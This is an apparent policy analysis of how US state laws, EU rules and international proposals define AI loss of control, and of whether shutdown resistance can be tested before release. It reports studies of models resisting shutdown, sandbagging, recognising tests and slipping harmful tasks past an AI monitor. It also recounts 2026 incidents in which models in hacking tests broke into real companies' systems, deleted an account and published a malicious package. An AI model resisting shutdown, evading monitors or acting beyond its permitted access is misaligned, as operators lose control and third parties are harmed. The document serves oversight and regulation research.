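Irreversibility plays no part in this definition. An accident that seriously injured 60 people could qualify even if they all recovered, but the permanent loss of an archive worth $900 million would be too small to qualify. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up slowly. If an AI system stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in unrelated frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the limit. Evading control counts only if it could lead to harm on this scale.

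Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and what they do about it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not ban anything, and companies choose their own capability thresholds for the outcomes the legislature defined. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes this as a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for ignoring its own framework or making false statements about it, but choosing a weak threshold does not by itself break the law.

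An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed a requirement for independent audits. They also narrowed several categories of reportable incidents to include only incidents that cause actual harm.

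That last change matters most for loss of control, which developers must report only if it causes death or bodily injury. This makes it a realised-outcome rule. The law does not define "loss of control". The same condition applies to theft of a model's weights. A third reportable category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

None of these three categories would cover a model that copied itself to servers abroad, evaded its developer for a month and did $900 million of damage to property, but injured nobody. The developer would have to report the same escape if one person broke an arm as a result.

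Deception is the exception, because developers must report it before anyone is hurt. It has to meet all of the following conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This does not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.
- The way it happens shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model that falsified its activity logs to hide that it had turned off monitoring might meet these conditions. A model that openly ignored a shutdown command would not, because it deceived nobody. Nor would a model that lied only to customers. The last condition is also hard to apply. The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers cannot judge with confidence whether an incident shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could reasonably claim to be unsure.

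Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

California may soon change these rules. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control more fully. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a list of events that developers can observe and would have to report whether or not any harm resulted, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. Such a list would partly answer the criticism that outcome rules act too late, and would be easier to apply than a test of "materially increased" risk.

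### How New York abandoned an outcome-based ban

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger rule. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) would have barred large developers from deploying models that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) also lists this prohibition in the version enacted in December 2025. This was a prospective-outcome rule, since a developer could break it by releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if the model never hurt anyone.

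The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. Under a compromise described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul signed the original bill and legislators agreed to replace much of it. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier version and uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents.

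California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already vetoed a similar ban in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. Both states instead enacted laws that require developers to explain how they handle such risks.

John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good argument against writing a particular test score into law, but a weaker one against banning unreasonable risk, since that standard can stay the same as models change. The ban's main weakness was that a developer might not know what counted as "unreasonable" until a court decided.

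New York's final law is still somewhat stricter than California's. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, a developer does not have to show that its model is safe. Compute and revenue trigger the duty to file, whether or not the model is dangerous.

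New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general had created a unit to enforce the law.

### Illinois adds independent audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York.

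An audit can catch a company that ignores its own safety framework, but it is less useful if the framework is weak. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. They do not have to decide whether the framework's capability thresholds are low enough to prevent a catastrophe. That version also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and its yearly audits begin in 2028.

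The three state laws have created something close to a common American standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, but describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Any flaw in the laws' shared definitions, such as the requirement for death or injury in cases of lost control, therefore now exists in all three states.

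### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of loss of control

The federal bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly. The definition includes a system that subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms, which most people would recognise as loss of control. It also includes a system that disobeys instructions, deviates from its operators' rules or operates beyond its intended scope, even if it causes no harm.

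Ordinary malfunctions can easily meet this definition. A chatbot that writes 120 words after its developer told it to stay under 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions. If a shop's delivery assistant helps a customer with algebra homework, it has operated beyond its intended scope. Most people would call these bugs, and in the scheme proposed by Stix and colleagues they would be Deviations at most.

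The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system, and the programme would collect data on how likely loss of control and other incidents are. A broad definition is tolerable for collecting data, because researchers may learn something from small failures. It would work badly as a trigger for emergency reports or a ban, since every advanced model sometimes disobeys an instruction.

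A better definition for those purposes would fall between this one and California's. It could require a failure that operators cannot promptly correct, but not an injury. That definition would cover a model that kept running for a day after its operators tried to stop it, but not one that failed to follow a single instruction.

### Kill switches

A kill switch is a safeguard, so a law that requires one still needs a trigger to specify which systems must have it. SB 1047 used compute and training cost. Before training a model above its thresholds, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 does not include the requirement.

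The idea has since returned in New York, where Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could in the future require safeguards such as an AI kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The RAISE Act does not require a kill switch.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. These rules do not yet apply. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mainly on what it is used for, rather than on its general ability or how likely it is to resist shutdown. A simple program that ranks job applicants' CVs may therefore need a stop button, while a much more capable general-purpose model may not.

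All these proposals concern whether people can stop a system. A law would need separate rules for when they must do so, and a shutdown order would achieve little if nobody could carry it out.

### International red lines

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should do or that nobody should use AI to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five in Beijing in March 2024. They cover self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception.

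The lines are worded differently, which affects when each would apply. Under one line, no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Read literally, this is a capability threshold, which a system could cross without ever making a copy. The line on power-seeking prohibits a system from taking actions that unduly increase its power, so a system would cross it only by acting. The cyberattack line combines a capability with its effects, because it prohibits the ability to carry out attacks without human help, but only attacks that would cause serious financial loss or similar harm.

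Self-replication depends on access as well as skill, since a model can copy its weights only if it can reach them. A regulator would have to decide whether a limit on self-replication covers the model alone or the whole system.

In September 2025, a group of scientists and former political leaders launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It left the final choice of red lines to governments but gave examples. One would ban systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would ban developing AI systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

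The termination principle comes close to making uncontrollability a trigger. It would apply during development, before a system had hurt anyone, and would not depend on how capable the system was. But it would have to specify who must be able to shut the system down. If the developer must be able to, the principle could ban every model with published weights, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. If only whoever is running a copy must be able to, nearly all of today's models might pass, including stolen ones.

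The deadline now looks almost certain to pass without a binding agreement. CSIS says international meetings have moved away from safety and towards national sovereignty, investment and adoption. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still calling for countries to agree on the basic principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Governments would still have to negotiate these subjects and decide which systems the agreement covers and what triggers each duty.

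### A treaty that limits compute to prevent an irreversible outcome

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a much more detailed proposal in 2025. Its researchers want to prevent anyone from building an AI system that far exceeds human abilities, because they expect that such a system could cause human extinction. Although that harm would be irreversible, the main trigger in their draft agreement is compute. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

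A rule that applied only after extinction would be useless. A rule based on prospective outcomes would require governments to agree on how likely extinction is, and a capability threshold would require tests good enough to give warning in time. Inspectors can count chips without that agreement or those tests, and they can do so before anyone trains a model.

The limit in MIRI's draft, 10^24 operations, is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so it would ban many models that pose no serious danger. It would also weaken as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what once took about 8 × 10^25. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make these improvements possible, but this research would be much harder to monitor than chips.

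The table compares the main laws and proposals. "Before" means that the duty can apply before any harm has happened.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Compute or capability; a serious incident for reports | Before; reports mostly after |
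| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Capability tiers and the provider's judgement of risk; specified incidents for reports | Before; reports mostly after |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Compute and revenue for a framework; the developer's own capability thresholds for safeguards; specified incidents for reports | Before for frameworks; after for most reports, but before for deception |
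| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement before operating | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus yearly audits | As in California |
| Original RAISE Act, replaced | Large developers | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Before |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, proposed | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Compute, for compulsory testing | Before |
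| Beijing red lines, proposed | All AI systems | Mostly capability; actions for power-seeking | Mostly before |
| Global Call's termination principle, proposed | Developers of AI systems | Inability to shut a system down after losing control | Before |
| MIRI draft agreement, proposed | Countries that join | Training compute and number of chips | Before |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | Countries that join | Still to be negotiated | Still to be negotiated |

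## Can irreversibility and shutdown resistance be tested before a system is released?

Anyone enforcing a ban on unreasonable risk, or on systems that people cannot switch off, would have to judge the danger before release. Testers can partly assess shutdown resistance in a laboratory by ordering a model to stop and recording what it does. It is much harder to test whether harm would be irreversible, because that depends on backups, access rights and staff, which are outside the model.

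### Palisade's experiments and Google DeepMind's reply

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown tests. They covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the set-up. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

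In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when Palisade wrote that shutdown took priority over everything else.

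*The Law of Stop* cites shutdown resistance rates of up to 97% for some models despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. According to a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, models in Palisade's tests resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward because developers would normally put a safety rule in the system prompt.

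Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, without being clearly told which instruction took priority. When the researchers made the priority clear and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting altogether. They still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a better model. They also complied when the shutdown came only after they had finished the task, which is hard to explain if they were trying to survive.

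The BlueDot replication supports this reply, although it tested only OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With the Google DeepMind wording, it resisted in none of another 100 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a good case that Palisade did not find a survival instinct, but their results are less reassuring about how models will behave in use. A rule about loss of control covers whether people can stop a system, whatever the reason it keeps going, and instructions in real workplaces are often ambiguous. Even when Palisade tried to give a clear instruction, Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of trials, so a developer can't assume that an instruction will work because it looks clear. But if some wording works reliably, operators have a safeguard that takes very little effort to use.

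Thorstad thinks the experiments support only narrow conclusions. Palisade used a single task in which nobody could be seriously hurt, and most of the resistance that remained when instructions were clear came from one model. These limits are a strong objection to using the results as evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The results show that some models can fail to obey an order to stop, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

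### Newer tests on ordinary software work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary work. They took recordings of AI agents doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop partway through each recording, and recorded the next response. The recordings came from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers working with an agent. The researchers tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of these three sources, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from an authorised operator.

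The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the real developers' sessions. The rates varied greatly between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% in any setting. These figures are not comparable with Palisade's. In ShutdownMod, an agent failed if it carried on working or asked to postpone the shutdown, but in Palisade's tests it failed only if it got past the shutdown and answered more problems.

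The rate depended heavily on whether agents could check who had sent the request. In a smaller set of tests, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents had to read, to see whether an outsider could stop the agents.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, without one | Obeyed a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
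| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

On Terminal-Bench 2, without a signature check, Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop but obeyed only one fake request. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost everyone, including the impostor. A law that penalised every failure to stop would therefore favour agents that any outsider could switch off. A hospital or power company might find such an agent more dangerous than one that is sometimes slow to obey.

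In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents gave the unfinished task as their reason. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget had nearly run out, it took this as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another 18.5% of failures in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. A regulator using such a test would have to decide whether to count these cases as failures.

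### Why the results may not carry over to real use

Biyani and colleagues tested only how agents respond after they receive a request to stop. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would count as fully compliant. The agents were also pursuing goals that people had given them in their instructions, so the tests don't show how a system would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal during training. The tasks all involved software, and an agent that stops fixing a bug when asked might behave differently when running a laboratory or negotiating a contract.

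The presence of other AI systems can also change test results. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running, and did so more often when they knew the scenario included other models. Testing one agent at a time would miss this behaviour.

The result of a sabotage test depends on where the test starts, and the same could be true of shutdown tests. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview did not go rogue when it began with an ordinary research task. But when the institute started it partway through a record that already contained steps towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models.

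Developers run much broader tests than these, but their results are hard to convert into a rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), its report of test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes about 4,100 test sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. Another AI model ran the sessions, and a third scored the behaviour, including any attempts at self-preservation. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose. A law could use such scores to require that each model be no worse than the last, but not to set an acceptable rate of resistance.

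Anthropic also lists situations that these sessions cover poorly, including very long tasks, groups of agents, non-English conversations, and tasks that an agent cannot finish without breaking out of its test environment. Testers can make a scenario more lifelike by replaying a real incident, as the UK institute did in 2026, but they can only replay kinds of failure that have already happened.

Some problems appear only when people start using a model for real work. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared later, while staff were using it under monitoring.

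### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A test is also less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness may appear in the model's output or stay hidden. Anthropic looks for hidden awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model showed hidden awareness of being tested in about 29% of the conversations in its main behavioural tests. Among individual responses, 7.6% showed hidden or open awareness and another 9.4% showed ambiguous signs. Awareness was particularly common in a few kinds of scenario, including self-preservation tests in which the model faced shutdown. In real programming sessions by Anthropic's staff, only 7 of about 2,700 responses (roughly 0.3%) showed any awareness. The model therefore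 seems to tell many tests apart from ordinary work, although Anthropic notes that real work with higher stakes might also look like a test.

Test awareness matters only if it changes behaviour. Anthropic found no obvious difference between the model's scores in the scenarios that aroused most suspicion and its scores in the others. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals linked to test awareness, misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped more with harmful requests, but self-preservation changed little. This is mildly reassuring about shutdown tests, although the experiment used an early version of the model and Anthropic could weaken the signals only slightly without producing nonsense.

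The problem persists in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 "significant" and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. Anthropic's September system card describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 took an unauthorised action even though its internal activity suggested that it regarded the situation as fake. A model that treats a shutdown test as a puzzle might resist more than it would in real use. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that models resist more often in real use than in tests.

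Using recordings of real work makes tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each recording came from a test. After the shutdown request, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for the real developers' sessions. Real conversations from a comparison set averaged a similar 0.81. However, the model under test may notice different clues from the two models that made these estimates.

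Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, threatens capability thresholds most directly, since a model that hid its hacking skill could stay below the level that requires safeguards. Anthropic had a model check 800 records of dangerous-capability tests on Mythos 5.1, and it found no significant signs of sandbagging in any of them. But this check might miss a model that hid its intentions well. OpenAI wrote of GPT-6 Astra that if it tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already doing this on safety tasks.

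OpenAI added a related warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### How much a clean record can rule out

Even if no model ever recognised a test, testers could not run enough tests to rule out rare behaviour. Suppose a model resists shutdown with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

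(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Now suppose that people use the model 100 million times a day, and that the test matches real use perfectly.

| Test runs with no resistance | Highest rate not ruled out | Cases per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, not predictions. A model that shows no resistance in 10,000 test runs may never resist shutdown at all, and if it does, most cases may be as harmless as a program that takes an extra minute to close. But to rule out more than one case a day, a developer would need 300 million test runs without resistance, as many runs as the model's users generate in three days.

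Runs that resemble each other provide even less evidence. In ShutdownMod, four models had no failures in 3,000 tests based on real developers' sessions. If these tests were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. But all 3,000 came from only 50 recordings. If resistance depended entirely on the kind of session, the tests would provide as much evidence as 50 independent runs, and a rate of almost 6% would still be possible.

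According to the September system card, Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model got around safety checks to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Even at a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test with 10,000 independent runs would have a 37% chance of missing the behaviour completely.

A model could also exploit the gap deliberately, by misbehaving so rarely that it would probably never do so during testing. To test whether its models could do this, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the testers supplied neither a source of randomness nor a method, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 attempts, when it should have taken it about 40 times. With that help, it took the action less than 1% of the time. Anthropic does not find the low rate reassuring in itself, because a model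 that acts even more rarely than it intends is harder to catch.

Capability tests have an advantage because a single success may be enough to show that a model can do something, while no number of tests can show that a model will never do something. This advantage disappears when testers want to show that a model lacks an ability, since it might succeed on the next attempt.

### Irreversibility depends on the deployment

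Testers can find out whether a model tends to take actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's September audit includes a score for "reckless tool-use", which covers actions that go beyond a user's request and could have hard-to-reverse side effects. For example, an agent might empty a whole folder when asked to delete one file. The loss would be permanent only if the user had no copy.

For harm of this kind, a simple estimate is

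irreversible losses = jobs × P(harmful act) × P(nobody stops it in time) × P(nobody can restore what was lost)

Suppose two companies each give the same agent a million jobs, and it does something destructive in one job out of 10,000. The first company's monitoring stops 90% of these acts before they do damage, and its backups fail 5% of the time, so it can expect 0.5 permanent losses. The second company has no monitoring or backups, so it can expect 100 permanent losses, 200 times as many with the same agent.

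Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the risk. If the first company's agent has permission to delete the backups, the acts that monitoring misses may destroy the backups too. In the worst case, the expected number of permanent losses rises from 0.5 to 10.

Detection is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because people often don't know what they have missed. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems, then discovered that its first search, of roughly 141,000 records, had left some records out. In August 2026 it found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing records. If the damage from such an incident could be undone only within a week, finding it seven months later would be too late, even if the act was harmless at first.

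A developer can still test before release whether harmful actions would be detected, if it specifies how the model will be monitored. For its September system card, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful task on a test computer alongside an ordinary one, while another AI model monitored it for suspicious behavior. Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task unnoticed in about 13% of attempts when it reasoned at length before acting, and in about 22% when it didn't. These figures cover one model, one monitor and one set of tasks, so they don't apply to a customer who uses a weaker monitor or none.

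A company that uses an AI agent can test recovery better than the agent's developer can. It can practise restoring its records from backups, cutting off the agent's access and running its business by hand for a day. These exercises test whether the company could undo a particular kind of damage, but not how often the agent would cause it. No one can run a similar exercise for an engineered pandemic or for a society's gradual loss of the skills it has handed over to machines.

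Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and this is clear without a test. A rule could require extra scrutiny of that step because it is irreversible, without anyone having to predict a harm. Someone would still have to judge whether the model was dangerous, probably by testing its capabilities.

### What risk models and safety cases can establish

A risk model traces the routes from a hazard to harm and estimates how likely and severe each one is. Jackson and colleagues describe the first large-scale use of this method on a complex machine, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors. The analysts started with an event such as a coolant leak, then worked out what would happen if each safety system succeeded or failed. They gave each success or failure a probability and used these to estimate the chance of a severe accident. The calculation for the two companies above is a very small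 version of the same method.

The method works best when engineers can list the ways a machine can fail, which Jackson and colleagues say is impossible for general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings. A reactor has a limited number of pipes and pumps, but an AI agent may later be given a tool its developer has never heard of. Ziosi and colleagues similarly say that misuse is hard to anticipate because a model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other software connected to it.

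Some newer methods, such as Bayesian networks, solve part of the problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It could show, for example, that backups are more likely to fail when the agent has permission to delete them. Analysts can also update it after new test results or incidents. But experts still have to supply many of the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues report that reliable ones are difficult to get. They add that for catastrophic risks, experts often disagree about which events belong in the diagram.

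A risk model is more useful for comparing safeguards than for producing a single probability of catastrophe. It could show that protecting backups would prevent more permanent losses than halving an agent's error rate, and this conclusion might hold across a wide range of assumptions. But the model can't include a route to harm that nobody has thought of. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

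A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For an agent that manages a company's servers, the argument might have four steps:

- Staff can disconnect the agent using equipment that it cannot reach.
- The agent has no access to the backups.
- A monitor alerts staff to destructive commands within a minute.
- Somebody is always on duty to respond.

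The company can test each of these claims directly, even by ordering the agent to try to defeat the safeguards. This is much easier than proving that the agent would never try, and evaluation awareness matters less when the testers have told the agent to do its best. However, the agent might underperform on purpose, and the argument would fail if an employee gave the agent access to the backups.

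Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview resembles a developer's safety case. It describes specific ways the model's misbehaviour could lead to serious harm and concludes that the risk is very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the evidence to say that testers had tried to defeat only one key part of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Because the argument is written down, readers can see which step the correction weakens. The correction also shows that a persuasive conclusion may rest on a test that covered less than it seemed to.

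A conclusion about risk can change even when a model's test results do not get much worse. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that pre-release tests remain necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and making developers renew their permission to operate.

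### The computability argument

Some computer scientists have argued that the problem is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Their proof uses a famous result from Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish or run forever. The argument goes as follows:

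1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes. By checking the new program for harm, the harm-checker would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
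4. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it isn't a reason to prefer capability thresholds to outcome criteria. If the new program ended by solving a virology problem instead of causing harm, the same steps would prove that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever solve that problem. The same steps also apply to resisting shutdown.

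The proof also does not rule out assurance for a particular system. It concerns a single procedure that must give the right answer for all programs, including ones designed to defeat it. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that prints the date and stops will clearly not resist shutdown.

A regulator could also use an imperfect checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse permission whenever it does. The regulator would block some safe systems, but would not approve a dangerous one as long as the checker's "safe" results were always correct. Developers could then design their systems so that the checker can reach a result. For example, nobody may be able to tell whether a program would ever finish on its own, but if a separate timer cuts the power after an hour, the program will stop by then.

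The practical difficulties are larger than the mathematical one. Nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a proof, and a proof about a program would still depend on assumptions about the people and machines around it. A timer that shuts the program down after an hour works only if the program has not copied itself elsewhere by then. But regulators in industries such as aviation accept a very small probability of failure instead of demanding certainty, and an AI regulator could do the same if it had good enough estimates of that probability.

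## How would each criterion have classified the AI events of 2026?

In 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations while taking hacking tests. Both kinds of criterion can be tested against published accounts of these attacks.

The tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were versions of "capture the flag", in which a model must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most a model can do.

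### Claude models in outside companies' systems

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the data.

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target in four separate runs. It downloaded users' email addresses and other records, and deleted a user's account. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack took up about 150 of roughly 2,070 actions and ended when the company's system stopped responding.
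- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another.
- An internal research model entered one company's system and downloaded files. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.
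- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. It had accidentally broken its own test target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried seven more times. The run ended when the model had used up its computing allowance.

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, only part of it on real targets. Nobody noticed at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion by its own models. It found the first three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. The two affected companies it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, in August.

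Anthropic said in July that it was working with those two companies to repair the damage. Its later assessment does not mention whether anyone restored the deleted account.

### AISI's test and the other intrusions

AISI had deliberately given its models internet access so they could download tools. It ran its challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

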